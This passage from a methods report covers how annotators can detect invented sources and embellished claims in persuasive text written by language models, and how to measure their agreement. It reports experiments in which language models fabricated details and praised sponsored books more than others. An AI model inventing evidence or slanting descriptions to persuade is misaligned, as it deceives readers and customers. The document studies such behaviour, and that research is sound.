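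| Embellishment | A plausible positive claim about the book's reception or cultural significance, stated as fact, that the entry neither supports nor contradicts | "Widely regarded as a landmark in the genre" |
| Negative Fabrication | A negative claim that the entry shows to be false | A book rated 4.6 described as having mixed reviews |
| Negative Embellishment | A plausible negative claim about the book's reception, stated as fact, that the entry neither supports nor contradicts | "Readers often find the middle section drags" |

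Salvi and colleagues had three other language models code all the conversations in which a model was trying to persuade. They instructed the three coders not to apply a code when in doubt, and counted a code as present only if all three had applied it.

For each conversation, the researchers compared the share of sponsored books whose descriptions received a given code with the share for the other books. In the main persuasion condition, Hard Fabrication was 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, and Embellishment 43 points. Because these figures are differences, a model that embellished every book equally would score zero for Embellishment.

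The catalogue makes Hard Fabrication easy to define, because every annotator checks a claim such as "rated 4.5" against the same rating in the book's entry. But the catalogue contains almost nothing about what critics thought, so nearly every claim about a book's reception counts as Embellishment, whether the model invented it or learned it from a real review. The catalogue comes from two Goodreads lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so many of the titles probably did receive the praise described in the models' text. The 43 points therefore can't be read as a measure of invented praise.

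The boundary between Hard Fabrication and Embellishment is unclear for awards. The definition in the main text gives an invented award as an example of Hard Fabrication. But the catalogue has no field for awards, and a book may have won a prize that its official description doesn't mention. The coding instructions leave awards out of their examples and require the catalogue to disprove a claim before it counts as Hard Fabrication, so a model following them should code an invented award as Embellishment. An annotator with web access could settle many such cases by checking the prize's list of winners, but this study uses "unverifiable" to mean unverifiable from the catalogue.

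In the Old Bailey experiment, a claim missing from the record counts as fabricated. That rule wouldn't work here, because a bookseller may truthfully say things about a book that aren't in its catalogue entry, whereas a trial's evidence list is supposed to contain every fact the speaker may use.

Two of the researchers coded 75 descriptions and agreed on all of them for Hard Fabrication, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 1.00. Their kappa for Embellishment was 0.82. The three models agreed less well, with an average kappa of 0.56 for Hard Fabrication and 0.61 for Embellishment. Nobody found any Negative Fabrication, so its kappa is undefined. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and annotators who always answer no would agree completely by chance.

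Salvi and colleagues don't say how many of the 75 descriptions contained a hard fabrication, but their agreement figures imply that there were two:

1. The descriptions that all three models marked were exactly the ones that both researchers marked.
2. The models disagreed on 8% of the descriptions, which is six.
3. Their Krippendorff's alpha, 0.512, implies 13 yes marks among the 225 that they gave.
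4. Each of the six disputed descriptions had one or two yes marks, so together they account for 6 to 12 of the 13. The rest must come in threes, which leaves one or two descriptions that all three models marked.
5. Only two is compatible with the models' average kappa of 0.561.

The perfect kappa therefore depends on two descriptions. If one researcher had missed one of them, kappa would have been 0.66. The two descriptions are also the only evidence that the models can find hard fabrications. A method that missed half of all fabrications would still have had a one in four chance of finding both.

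The same kind of calculation for Embellishment shows that both researchers marked eight descriptions and only one of them marked another three. The models unanimously marked six of the eight and no others. This suggests that the unanimous vote undercounts embellishment, but the evidence is weak because there are so few cases.

### What a failed search proves

When the annotator can't find a source, the chance that it is invented depends on three things: how common invented sources are in the material, how often her search finds real ones, and how often it wrongly matches an invented one to something. Bayes' rule combines them. If *p* is the share of sources that are invented, *s* the share of real sources that the search finds, and *m* the share of invented sources that it wrongly matches, then:

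probability that an unfound source is invented = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]

The table applies this to 10,000 cited sources, with *m* at 2%.

| Invented sources | Real sources that the search finds | Invented and not found | Real but not found | Probability that an unfound source is invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 1,960 | 400 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 95% | 98 | 495 | 0.17 |
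| 20% | 60% | 1,960 | 3,200 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 60% | 98 | 3,960 | 0.02 |

The annotator searches equally well in the first two rows, which differ only in how many invented sources there were to begin with. Five out of six unfound sources are invented in the first row, compared with one out of six in the second.

Both starting shares are realistic for scholarly references. Rao and Callison-Burch report that earlier studies found between 18% and 95% of references written by language models to be fictitious, depending on the model and how researchers asked for them. The share is much lower in published and posted papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) lists Zhao and colleagues' estimates for 2025, which range from 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. Neither range applies directly to persuasive text. An annotator should at least know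 whether a language model wrote the whole text, because a failed search is then stronger evidence that a source was invented.

The calculation is easier in odds. A failed search multiplies the odds that a source is invented by (1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *s*). This is 0.98 ÷ 0.05, or about 20, for the better search in the table and 0.98 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.5, for the worse one. If 20% of sources are invented, the odds before the search are 1 to 4. A failed search raises them to about 5 to 1 with the better search and about 0.6 to 1 with the worse one.

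Repeating the worse search in a different place would raise the probability from 0.38 to 0.60, but only if the second search were independent of the first, which it usually isn't. A district report missing from one academic database will probably be missing from the next.

Researchers can estimate *s* by searching for sources they know are real. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares citations by people and by language models in scientific papers, and ran both through the same matching program. The program matched a high share of the human references but between 39.5% and 81.9% of the models' references, so the study could attribute the gap to the models instead of the program. For persuasive text, a fair test set would need local reports and news stories as well as journal articles, since a search that finds 95% of articles may find a much smaller share of local reports.

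Automatic tools can perform much worse than either search in the table. Badalova and Mayr tried five citation checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems in the other 33. The tools accepted between 18 and 51 of the 71 verified references (25% to 72%) and missed between 1 and 15 of the 33 problematic ones.

A flag from Hallucinator, the most informative of the five, would roughly double the odds that a reference is problematic. Hallucinator flagged 88% of the problematic references and 39% of the verified ones, so a flag would raise the probability of a problem from 20% to 36%, or from 1% to about 2%. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the verified ones, so its flags did not help distinguish the two groups on this set. The test was small, some failures came from misreading PDFs rather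 than from searching, and "problematic" also covered real works with wrong details. The results still support Badalova and Mayr's advice to check every flag by hand.

Wrong matches have little effect on the result for an unfound source, since raising *m* from 2% to 10% would lower the 0.83 only to 0.82. They matter more when a search succeeds, because invented works can get into databases. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in language technology papers, found a Google Scholar entry for one of those references.

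The rule also explains why the annotator could call item B invented but not item C. If a search finds 99.9% of journals that have reached a fourteenth volume, not finding the journal in item B raises the probability that it is invented from 20% to 99.6%, or from 1% to 91%. Item C might come from a school district's own survey of parents. If a search finds only 30% of such surveys, not finding this one raises the probability that it is invented from 20% to 26%.

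### Three policies for an undecided case

Researchers can count an undecided source as invented, count it as genuine, or give it a third label.

The argument for counting evidence that annotators cannot check as invented is that whoever cites evidence bears the burden of proof. The writer chose the source and could have said where to find it, while the reader may have no way of checking. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, notes that many fact-checking organisations mark a claim as refuted, or something similar, if no supporting evidence exists, even if they have no evidence against it. Counting uncheckable evidence as invented also stops a language model from benefiting from vagueness, since "a recent study" would count against it as much as an invented title.

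The burden of proof gives readers good reason to withhold belief, but it doesn't show that the writer invented the source. At the rates in the first row of the table, one in six of the sources that this policy labels invented would be real, and at those in the second row, five in six would be. The errors would also affect some texts more than others. A persuasive text about schools in rural Portugal might cite local reports in Portuguese, and an annotator who searches in English would rate it less honest than an equally careful text about Oregon.

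Counting undecided cases as genuine protects writers from false accusations, which matters most when a label can damage someone's career. Denny and colleagues follow a version of this policy, calling a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches fail to find it and it also contains something verifiably false, such as an impossible page range. They found 3 such references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These counts are best treated as minimums, because they leave out invented references with no detail that anyone can disprove.

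Persuasive text written by a language model in an experiment has no author to protect, and the policy rewards the model for inventing things that nobody can look up. In the bookselling conversations, it would keep the 3-point difference in Hard Fabrication and discard the 43-point difference in Embellishment, although some of the embellishments may have been just as false.

Several fact-checking datasets avoid both errors by using a third label. *AVeriTeC* has annotators choose "not enough evidence" when support is missing, even if the original fact-checkers marked the claim as refuted. They may still choose "refuted" if they find evidence that the claim is unlikely. The annotator similarly labelled the 23% in item A "contradicted" without finding its origin.

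The main objection is that annotators disagree about which claims are refuted and which lack enough evidence to judge. *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that require several facts to check, gives the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The supplied fact concerns a film by an English director. This seems to refute the claim, but Bale could have made another film that year, so the correct label is "not enough info". *HoVer* calls the boundary between the two labels subjective and combines them into "not supported".

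Annotators are also often unsure. *VeriTrail* (2025), which tests ways of tracing claims in language models' output back to source texts, had annotators label 560 claims and report when they were unsure. For 44% of the claims, at least one annotator was unsure, and even on the rest, agreement was only 0.68 (Krippendorff's alpha).

Some of this disagreement would remain without the third label, even if annotators could only answer yes or no. *VERISCORE* (2024), which checks claims in long texts written by language models against search results, found some claims that every annotator considered inconclusive. Its annotators disagreed on others for reasons that included misread names, long and complicated claims, and evidence that supported a claim only indirectly.

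A tired annotator can also use a third label to avoid further work. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to *FEVER*, discourages this by requiring annotators to record evidence even when they choose "not enough information". When an annotator can't find a source, the equivalent is to record where she searched, for how long, in which languages and what stopped her. She can also record how likely she thinks it is that the source exists, as Wührl and colleagues' annotators did.

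The third label, "unverifiable", is the best default because researchers can reclassify the sources later. Those who believe that the burden of proof lies with the writer can count every unverifiable source against the model, and more cautious researchers can leave them all out. If annotators had labelled these sources "invented" or "genuine" instead, researchers would have to repeat the searches to separate them.

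## A working procedure for annotators

Two annotators who accept the same definitions can still label a text differently if they ask the questions in a different order or stop searching at different points. The procedure below specifies the order and when to stop. It combines steps that researchers have used separately, mostly on scholarly references, and none of the studies discussed here tried the whole sequence on persuasive text.

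| Step | What the annotator does | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | Divides the text into sentences or clauses | Used for fallacies, but not compared with unsplit text |
| 2. Mark | Marks every study, number, person and body offered as evidence | Not for invented evidence |
| 3. Identify | Asks whether the text gives any detail that could single out a source | No |
| 4. Search | Looks for the source, and for any number, within a fixed limit | Yes, for scholarly references and medical claims |
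| 5. Record | Writes down the search and what it found | In use, but its effect on labels is unknown |
| 6. Label | Asks about existence, then support, then relevance | Existence and support, but not relevance or the order |

In step 2, item A of the school-week passage gets two entries, one for the study and one for the 23%, because they can have different labels. Both annotators should mark the text separately and merge their lists before either labels anything. In the propaganda study by Da San Martino and colleagues, most disagreements arose because one annotator had overlooked a passage. Merging the lists prevents such disagreements.

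### One label per text or one per item

Suppose that two annotators look for invented evidence in two passages, each with five items.

| | First annotator marks | Second annotator marks | Labels for the whole text | Labels for the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | Only B | Only C | Both yes | Same for 3 of 5 |
| Passage 2 | Nothing | Only C | One no, one yes | Same for 4 of 5 |

The annotators seem to agree perfectly on passage 1 when they give each text one label, but they disagree about both of the items that matter. When they label each item instead, they seem to agree fairly well on passage 2, even though they disagree about whether the text contains any invented evidence. Researchers should collect labels for items and derive each text's label from them, since they can't derive item labels from a text's label.

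Annotators can agree on a label for different reasons. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), annotators looked for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, and wrote out each argument they found. Two of them agreed that a tweet about children's vaccines contained an enthymeme, and only their written versions showed that one based the argument on the use of false data and the other on a supposed plan for political control.

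When a claim has several citations, the annotator also has to decide whether to judge them together or separately. In *MedCite* (2025), which tests citations in medical answers, annotators first judge whether all the citations for a statement fully support it as a group, and then whether each one does so alone. If a persuasive text cites one real study and one invented study for the same claim, the group can pass because the real study is enough to support it. The annotator therefore needs to label whether each citation exists and whether it supports each claim it is cited for.

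### Why existence comes before support, and support before relevance

The annotator checks whether the cited work exists before asking whether it supports the claim. If she began with support, she might accept an invented citation because other research agrees with the claim. For example, if a text cites an invented paper for the claim that maths scores fell in Oregon, she might find Thompson's real study, which reports a fall, and accept the citation. Looking for the cited work first prevents this mistake and, if the work exists, gives her the document she needs to check support. The manual protocol in *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, follows a similar order. Annotators search, compare the details and decide whether the work exists before they confirm that a citation is hallucinated.

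When judging whether a source supports a claim, the annotator has to ignore her own view of whether the claim is true. The guidelines for *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, tell annotators to accept a claim that the cited excerpt supports, even if they suspect the source is wrong. Annotators must also reject a true claim if the excerpt doesn't support it.

She should also check what the citation is for. *ATTRICITE* (2026), a project that trains a model to find the paper a passage cites, includes a hand check of 100 citations from machine learning papers. Only 68 directly supported the surrounding claim, and another 20 gave background. A persuasive text that says "Thompson has studied this question" does not misrepresent Thompson just because his study doesn't support the writer's conclusion.

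Trained annotators can agree well on whether an assertion is supported. For *GANDR* (2026), a system that checks legal answers, two annotators with legal training sorted 148 assertions into supported, partly supported, unsupported and miscited. They gave the same label to 88.5% of the assertions, with a kappa of 0.846. But the answers had already been split into single assertions, so the annotators didn't have to do steps 1 and 2.

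Annotators check relevance last because it depends on what the expert said. A chemist may have commented on a stone's age, which she can judge, while the text credits her with a view on its style. Checking relevance first could also make annotators less careful, since a suitable job title makes an invented quotation look credible. This order also saves work, because relevance requires the most judgement and annotators need to assess it only for authorities that pass the earlier checks.

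The one exception is that an annotator who can't settle existence or support should still ask about relevance whenever the text names the expert's field, as in item D.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, use a different order for reports written by AI research agents, checking whether the link works, then whether the page is relevant, then whether it supports the claim. "Relevant" here means only that the page is about the same topic, which is easier to judge than expertise. Annotators still need to check support when a citation passes the first two checks. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its citations were on topic, but only 47.7% passed the check for support. That last figure may be somewhat too low, because a language model did the judging and marked uncertain cases as failures, and because the method applied a citation at the end of a passage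 to all the uncited sentences before it.

### Where to stop searching

"Not found" means the same thing for two annotators only if they searched equally hard. Automatic checkers limit the search in advance. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) allows three lookups per reference: the DOI if there is one, then the title in each of two databases, with up to five candidates from each. References that remain doubtful go into a separate "unresolved" class. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) checks ten candidates from one index, then sends unresolved cases to a language model that can search the web.

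Limits like these work well for scholarly references. *GhostCite* (2026), which measures how often language models invent citations, reports a manual check of 400 references that its program had rejected. The program was right about 392 of them. Of the eight it wrongly rejected, four were sources other than papers, three were poorly indexed and one was from another field. Persuasive texts often cite reports and news stories, so the same program would probably make many more mistakes on them.

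A reasonable limit for persuasive text, although an untested one, is ten minutes per item and a fixed list of places:

- For a scholarly work, two bibliographic indexes and the open web.
- For a report or survey, the website of the organisation that issued it and the open web.
- For a number without a source, three differently worded web searches.
- For a text about a place where people speak another language, one further search in that language.

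The annotator can stop early if she finds the source, but she shouldn't search past the limit just because a claim looks suspicious. Otherwise, the share of unverifiable items would depend partly on which claims she found hard to believe.

### What to record

The record should let someone else repeat the decision. This is a made-up record for item B:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Queries | The full title; the journal's name; both surnames with "school week" |
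| Places searched | Two bibliographic indexes, a register of journals, the open web |
| Date and time spent | 6 October 2026, nine minutes |
| Best match | No similar title, and no journal of that name |
| Rule applied | A journal said to be in its fourteenth volume does not exist, so the source is invented |

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) shows why the best match is worth keeping. An automatic check of 5,514 citations in 50 surveys of AI research classed 939 of them, or 17%, as "phantoms". The program had saved each citation's similarity to its best match, so İlter could divide the phantoms further. For 737, the best match was between 25% and 50% similar, and İlter attributes these failures to text garbled during extraction from PDFs. Another 154 had a DOI that led nowhere. For the remaining 48, or 0.9% of all citations, the best match was less than 25% similar. This division relies on a similarity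 threshold, so 48 isn't a reliable count of invented sources. But a reader given only the 17% figure would have no reason to suspect that most of the phantoms might be real papers.

The search date matters because the same search can give a different result later. A database may add a real report that was missing, or a real page may disappear. An invented work may also get a Google Scholar entry after other papers copy the reference, as Zhao and colleagues found. Without a date, nobody can tell whether the annotator made a mistake or the record changed.

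An annotator should save a copy of any page she bases a label on. *A Multi-Surface Consistency Audit of Software Citation Metadata* (2026) checked its program's decisions by hand against saved copies instead of the live web, to see whether they were correct given what the program had retrieved. This check uncovered a systematic error in how the program read authors' names. A new search tests whether the label is still right, which is a different question.

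### Training, double annotation and adjudication

Annotators should practise on texts that won't count towards the results. Pastor and Oostdijk developed their guidelines with three annotators over four practice sets. Agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was close to zero in the first set, with an alpha of 0.018. Alpha rose to 0.454 by the third set, after the researchers required annotators to write out each argument and defined more precisely which topics counted. It fell in the fourth, and a review found that one annotator's work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of a set.

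Researchers need fresh texts to find out whether training worked. The hand check in *ATTRICITE* found that 10 of 100 citations had the wrong paper recorded and that one passage was unusable. After improving the procedure, the researchers checked 100 new records and found one fault. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of records, because the second sample excluded every record that had already needed a correction or a ruling.

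After training, two annotators should label every item without seeing each other's work. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), which tests whether AI reviewers notice contradictions in papers, has a protocol that gives each annotator the items in a different random order, with model names and automatic verdicts removed. The scoring program doesn't calculate anything until both sheets are complete, so nobody can report a partial result.

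Even with training and shared guidelines, agreement can depend heavily on who does the work. In Pastor and Oostdijk's main study, five annotators labelled 1,482 tweets in batches, with at least three people labelling each tweet. Alpha for the three labels (unstated premise, unstated conclusion or neither) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753:

| Annotators | Alpha in each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.693, 0.753 |
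| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.324, 0.381, 0.544 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.218, 0.280 |

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the spread mainly to the mix of annotators. The table can't prove this, because the batches contained different tweets. Better evidence comes from another 186 tweets that all five annotators labelled. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 agreed strongly with one another on these, with kappa reaching 0.803 for one pair, while 4 and 5 agreed less well with the rest. But the mix of annotators can't fully explain the spread, because alpha varied from 0.324 to 0.544 among the same three people.

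A study that compares language models should give every team of annotators some texts from every model. Otherwise, a difference between teams could be mistaken for a difference between models. Researchers should also limit how long annotators work each day, since Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators reported that their work got noticeably worse after two hours.

When two annotators disagree, a third person, the adjudicator, decides the final label. Pastor and Oostdijk's two validators saw the earlier annotations before choosing one or writing their own, and they agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed among themselves. Pastor and Oostdijk don't treat this as evidence that the majority was right, and they calculate agreement from the original annotations only. An adjudicator of invented evidence could avoid some of the influence of earlier labels by reading both search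 records with the labels hidden, although this too is untested.

How to resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. If one annotator found the source and the other didn't, the adjudicator opens it and checks. If they read a rule differently, the rule needs rewriting, and earlier items that relied on it need rechecking. Annotators should also be able to mark an item for discussion, as they can in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), a study of claims that go further than their cited passages.

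Some researchers would rather keep annotators' disagreements than resolve them. Pastor and Oostdijk argue that some disagreements reflect real differences in how people read a text. In a preliminary test, a model trained on the spread of labels found 71% of the tweets with enthymemes, compared with 61% for one trained on majority labels. This argument has some force for judging relevance, where fields overlap, but little for judging existence, because a paper either exists or doesn't. Keeping the original labels alongside the final ones preserves the disagreements while still resolving them.

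### Items A to E, labelled

| Item | Label | Deciding step | Might careful annotators differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the study | Unverifiable | Search: several studies fit the details | Unlikely |
| A: the 23% | Contradicted | Search: research on Oregon rules out a general rise of this size | Yes |
| B | Invented source | Search: neither the article nor the journal exists | Unlikely |
| C | Unverifiable | Search: no origin for the 78%, and no evidence against it | Unlikely, if they search equally hard |
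| D | Irrelevant authority | Relevance: the prize is for physics and the claim is about schools | Yes |
| E | Unverifiable | Identify: there is no person or body to search for | Unlikely |

Annotators disagree over the 23% because they read the sentence differently. An annotator who takes it as a claim about Oregon's schools in general will label it contradicted. One who thinks it could describe a single district will label it unverifiable, because statewide averages can't rule out a large rise in one place. The text mentions no district, so the adjudicator should prefer the first reading.

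An annotator who can't find the quotation in item D may stop there and choose unverifiable. Under the exception for experts whose field is named, she should go on to judge relevance, but she might still object that "most sensible" is a value judgement on which nobody is an expert. If the study reports one label per text, disagreement over item D matters more than disagreement over item A, because item B is enough to label the passage as containing invented evidence, whatever the annotators decide about the 23%, while the label for false authority depends entirely on item D.

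## How to measure agreement on yes-or-no labels

Two annotators who follow the same procedure will still disagree about some texts. Researchers usually summarise their agreement in a single number, most often Cohen's kappa, and readers use it to decide how much to trust the labels. When a label is rare, kappa can be close to zero even when the annotators gave the same answer for nine texts in ten. Other measures calculated from the same labels can be close to 1.

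### The formulas

For two annotators and a yes-or-no label, every measure below comes from four counts:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: yes** | *a* | *b* |
| **First annotator: no** | *c* | *d* |

The number of items is *n* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. The first annotator says yes at the rate *p*₁ = (*a* + *b*) ÷ *n* and the second at the rate *p*₂ = (*a* + *c*) ÷ *n*. The average of the two rates is *p*.

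Raw agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both, (*a* + *d*) ÷ *n*. It can mislead because two people who say no to almost everything will agree on most items without reading them. The other measures therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce, and rescale the result so that perfect agreement scores 1:

score = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

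They differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, set out the alternatives side by side:

| Measure | Chance agreement | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) | Each annotator labels at random, at her own rate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 2*n* ÷ (2*n* − 1) | Both label at random at the average rate, with a correction for small samples |
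| PABAK | 0.5 | Both toss a coin |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | Chance agreement is never above 0.5, and falls as a label becomes rarer |

PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) uses a fixed value for chance agreement, so it equals 2 × raw agreement − 1 and adds no information to raw agreement. AC1's chance term does depend on how often annotators say yes, although *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes it as independent.

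Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, treats alpha and kappa as equivalent for two annotators who label every item. The two values are usually close, but alpha is lower when one annotator says yes much more often than the other.

Two simpler measures do not correct for chance agreement. Agreement on yes cases is 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*), the share of all yes marks that fall on items both annotators marked yes. Agreement on no cases is 2*d* ÷ (2*d* + *b* + *c*).

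### BAIT's rarest label

*BAIT* is a benchmark of news passages that may trigger a reader's biases. Two annotators decided whether each of nine triggers occurred in each of 50 articles. The rarest trigger was the bandwagon effect, which presents a claim as something most people already believe. One annotator marked it in three articles and the other in four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50.

These figures determine all four counts. The annotators gave seven yes marks in total. Five are on the five articles they disagreed about, so the other two must be on one article that both marked yes.

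| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: yes** | 1 | 2 |
| **First annotator: no** | 3 | 44 |

Kappa follows in three steps:

1. Raw agreement is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90.
2. Chance agreement is (0.06 × 0.08) + (0.94 × 0.92) = 0.87.
3. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23.

The last step uses the unrounded chance agreement, 0.8696. For AC1, the average yes rate is 0.07, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.13 and the score is (0.90 − 0.13) ÷ (1 − 0.13) = 0.89.

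The next table adds a comparison that studies rarely print, the average score of two people who marked three and four articles at random.

| Measure | BAIT's annotators | Random marking |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on yes cases | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Agreement on no cases | 0.95 | 0.93 |

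Suppose the label had been "contains an invented source" and a reader wanted to know whether the annotators can recognise one. The raw agreement of 0.90 doesn't show this, because 44 of the 45 agreements are joint noes. These joint noes also raise PABAK, AC1 and the agreement on "no" cases, and random marking would have scored nearly as high.

Agreement on yes cases shows most directly whether the two annotators marked the same texts. Here it is 0.29, which means that most of the texts one annotator marked were not marked by the other. The published rate would therefore depend on the choice of annotator. Of the 50 texts, one (2%) counts as containing an invented source if both annotators must say yes, and six (12%) do if either is enough.

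Kappa also indicates that the annotators agreed more than chance would predict, but the only evidence for this is one article that both marked. Two people marking three and four articles at random would have at least one in common 23% of the time. Kappa would have been −0.06 if one annotator had missed that article, and 0.46 if the second annotator had also marked one of the first annotator's other two.

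Low kappas can have other causes. For *BAIT*'s negativity label, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other 11, with a kappa of 0.47. The published figures imply that they agreed on 37 articles, which is possible only if all 11 were among the 24. The annotators apparently looked for the same thing, but one needed more of it before saying yes. A clearer threshold in the codebook might fix that. The bandwagon label has too few cases to tell whether the codebook, the annotators or chance caused the disagreement.

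### The dispute over high agreement and low kappa

*High Agreement but Low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two paradoxes. In the first, annotators agree on nearly every item but kappa is low because one label dominates, as with the bandwagon effect. In the second, kappa rises when the annotators' yes rates move further apart while agreement stays the same. One of *BAIT*'s annotators marked three articles and the other marked four, with one in common. They agreed on 45 articles, and kappa was 0.23. If they had marked one and six, again with one in common, they would still have agreed on 45, but kappa would have been 0.26.

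Critics argue that kappa uses an unrealistic model of chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that Cohen's formula assumes that annotators always guess, so it can't account for agreement that comes from expertise. If 44 articles contain no bandwagon appeal, two competent readers should both say no to all 44, and it seems wrong to attribute most of that agreement to luck. Gwet blames the paradox on this formula, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, and designed AC1 so that chance agreement can't exceed 0.5.

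Another problem with kappa is that it is always zero when one annotator gives every item the same label and the other doesn't, however high their raw agreement. If one annotator marks none of 100 texts and the other marks two, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 0.98, so kappa is zero. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, where some sets of labels had a kappa of 0.000 despite high raw agreement. If both annotators use the same single label for every item, kappa is undefined, as it was for one code in the bookselling study.

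Some researchers have therefore given kappa less weight or dropped it. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) looked for reviews in which users ask for an explanation of how an app works. Pairs of annotators agreed on 95% of 485 reviews, with a kappa of 0.50 and an AC1 of 0.95. Unterbusch and colleagues say kappa is not meaningful when labels are this unbalanced, and conclude from AC1 that agreement was nearly perfect. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tests language models' economic advice in India, reports only PABAK for its check of translated text, with scores of 0.97 and 0.99.

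The main reply is that AC1 and PABAK can be high even when annotators have shown no ability to find the rare cases. Menzner and Leidner point out that both can be above zero for annotators who label independently at the same skewed rate. Suppose two people each mark 20 of 400 texts as yes at random. On average, they will agree on 362 texts, one that both marked and 361 that neither marked. PABAK is then 0.81 and AC1 is 0.90, while kappa is zero and agreement on yes cases is 0.05.

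AC1 can be high even when the annotators never agree on a yes. In one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, all the agreement falls on one label, and kappa is negative while AC1 is very close to raw agreement. The paper presents this as an example of kappa's paradox. For someone studying rare cases of invented evidence, kappa is more useful here, because the annotators did not find a single case in common.

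The full table for the app reviews, which Unterbusch and colleagues print, supports a less favourable conclusion than theirs. At least one annotator marked 37 reviews as asking for an explanation, but both marked only 13 of them. Agreement on yes cases was 0.52. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews did not ask for an explanation, but this matters less because the project's purpose was to find the ones that did.

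Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than versions of kappa did. But when a label is rare, AC1 is stable largely because it mostly reflects the articles that both annotators labeled no. The two changes that moved *BAIT*'s kappa from −0.06 to 0.46 would have moved AC1 only from 0.86 to 0.91, although they raised the number of articles that both annotators labeled yes from zero to two. Menzner and Leidner also report Vach and Gerke's (2023) objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of correcting an estimate of the same thing.

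Whether to count cases where both annotators answer "no" depends on what they did to reach that answer. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers checking an aircraft against a list of possible defects. Most boxes should stay empty, and two engineers who leave the same box empty have confirmed something useful. But annotators who disagree about whether an ambiguous drawing shows a rabbit or a duck will agree that it shows none of a hundred other animals. Adding those animals to the form would raise their raw agreement without making them better at the task.

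In a study of invented evidence, when both annotators answer no, their agreement is informative if they both searched for every source in the text and found it. It means little if the text cites no sources or if they only skimmed the text. Adding 450 texts that cite nothing to the bandwagon table would raise both raw agreement and AC1 to 0.99, but kappa would rise only to 0.28, and agreement on yes cases would stay at 0.29. For the same reason, agreement looks better when it is calculated over every sentence of a text than over only the sentences that offer evidence.

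The critics are right that a kappa of 0.23 doesn't make the annotators' noes unreliable. But when inventions are rare, the low kappa correctly indicates that the study has little evidence about the cases that matter. Kappa's main defect is that it can be low because annotators disagree or because the sample has too few cases, and a reader needs the full table to tell these problems apart. The choice of measure hardly matters for common labels. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), where about 61% of the double-labelled news articles had the feature, kappa was 0.74, PABAK 0.75 and AC1 0.76.

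### Two kappas of 0.56 for authority

*BAIT*'s kappa for authority bias was 0.56. Jones and colleagues, who tagged persuasive conversations about quiz questions, report the same kappa for their authority tag, but the two values come from very different agreement tables.

Authority was rare in the conversations. Jones and colleagues report that two of the researchers agreed on 95% of 140 conversations. With the kappa of 0.56, this implies that both tagged authority in five conversations, only one did in another seven, and neither did in the remaining 128. Agreement on yes cases was therefore 0.59.

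*BAIT* doesn't give each annotator's count for the authority trigger, but 19 of the 50 articles have it in the final labels. If each annotator marked about that many, they agreed on roughly 80% of the articles. The same kappa can therefore correspond to 80% raw agreement for a common label and 95% for a rare one.

Neither figure is precise. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample. For the authority tag it runs from about 0.27 to 0.85, and for *BAIT* from about 0.3 to 0.8, under the same assumption about the annotators' counts. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists a popular scale by Landis and Koch, on which kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and above 0.80 almost perfect. On this scale, the interval for the authority tag runs from fair to almost perfect, and the one for *BAIT*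 from fair to about the threshold for almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-off points were arbitrary.

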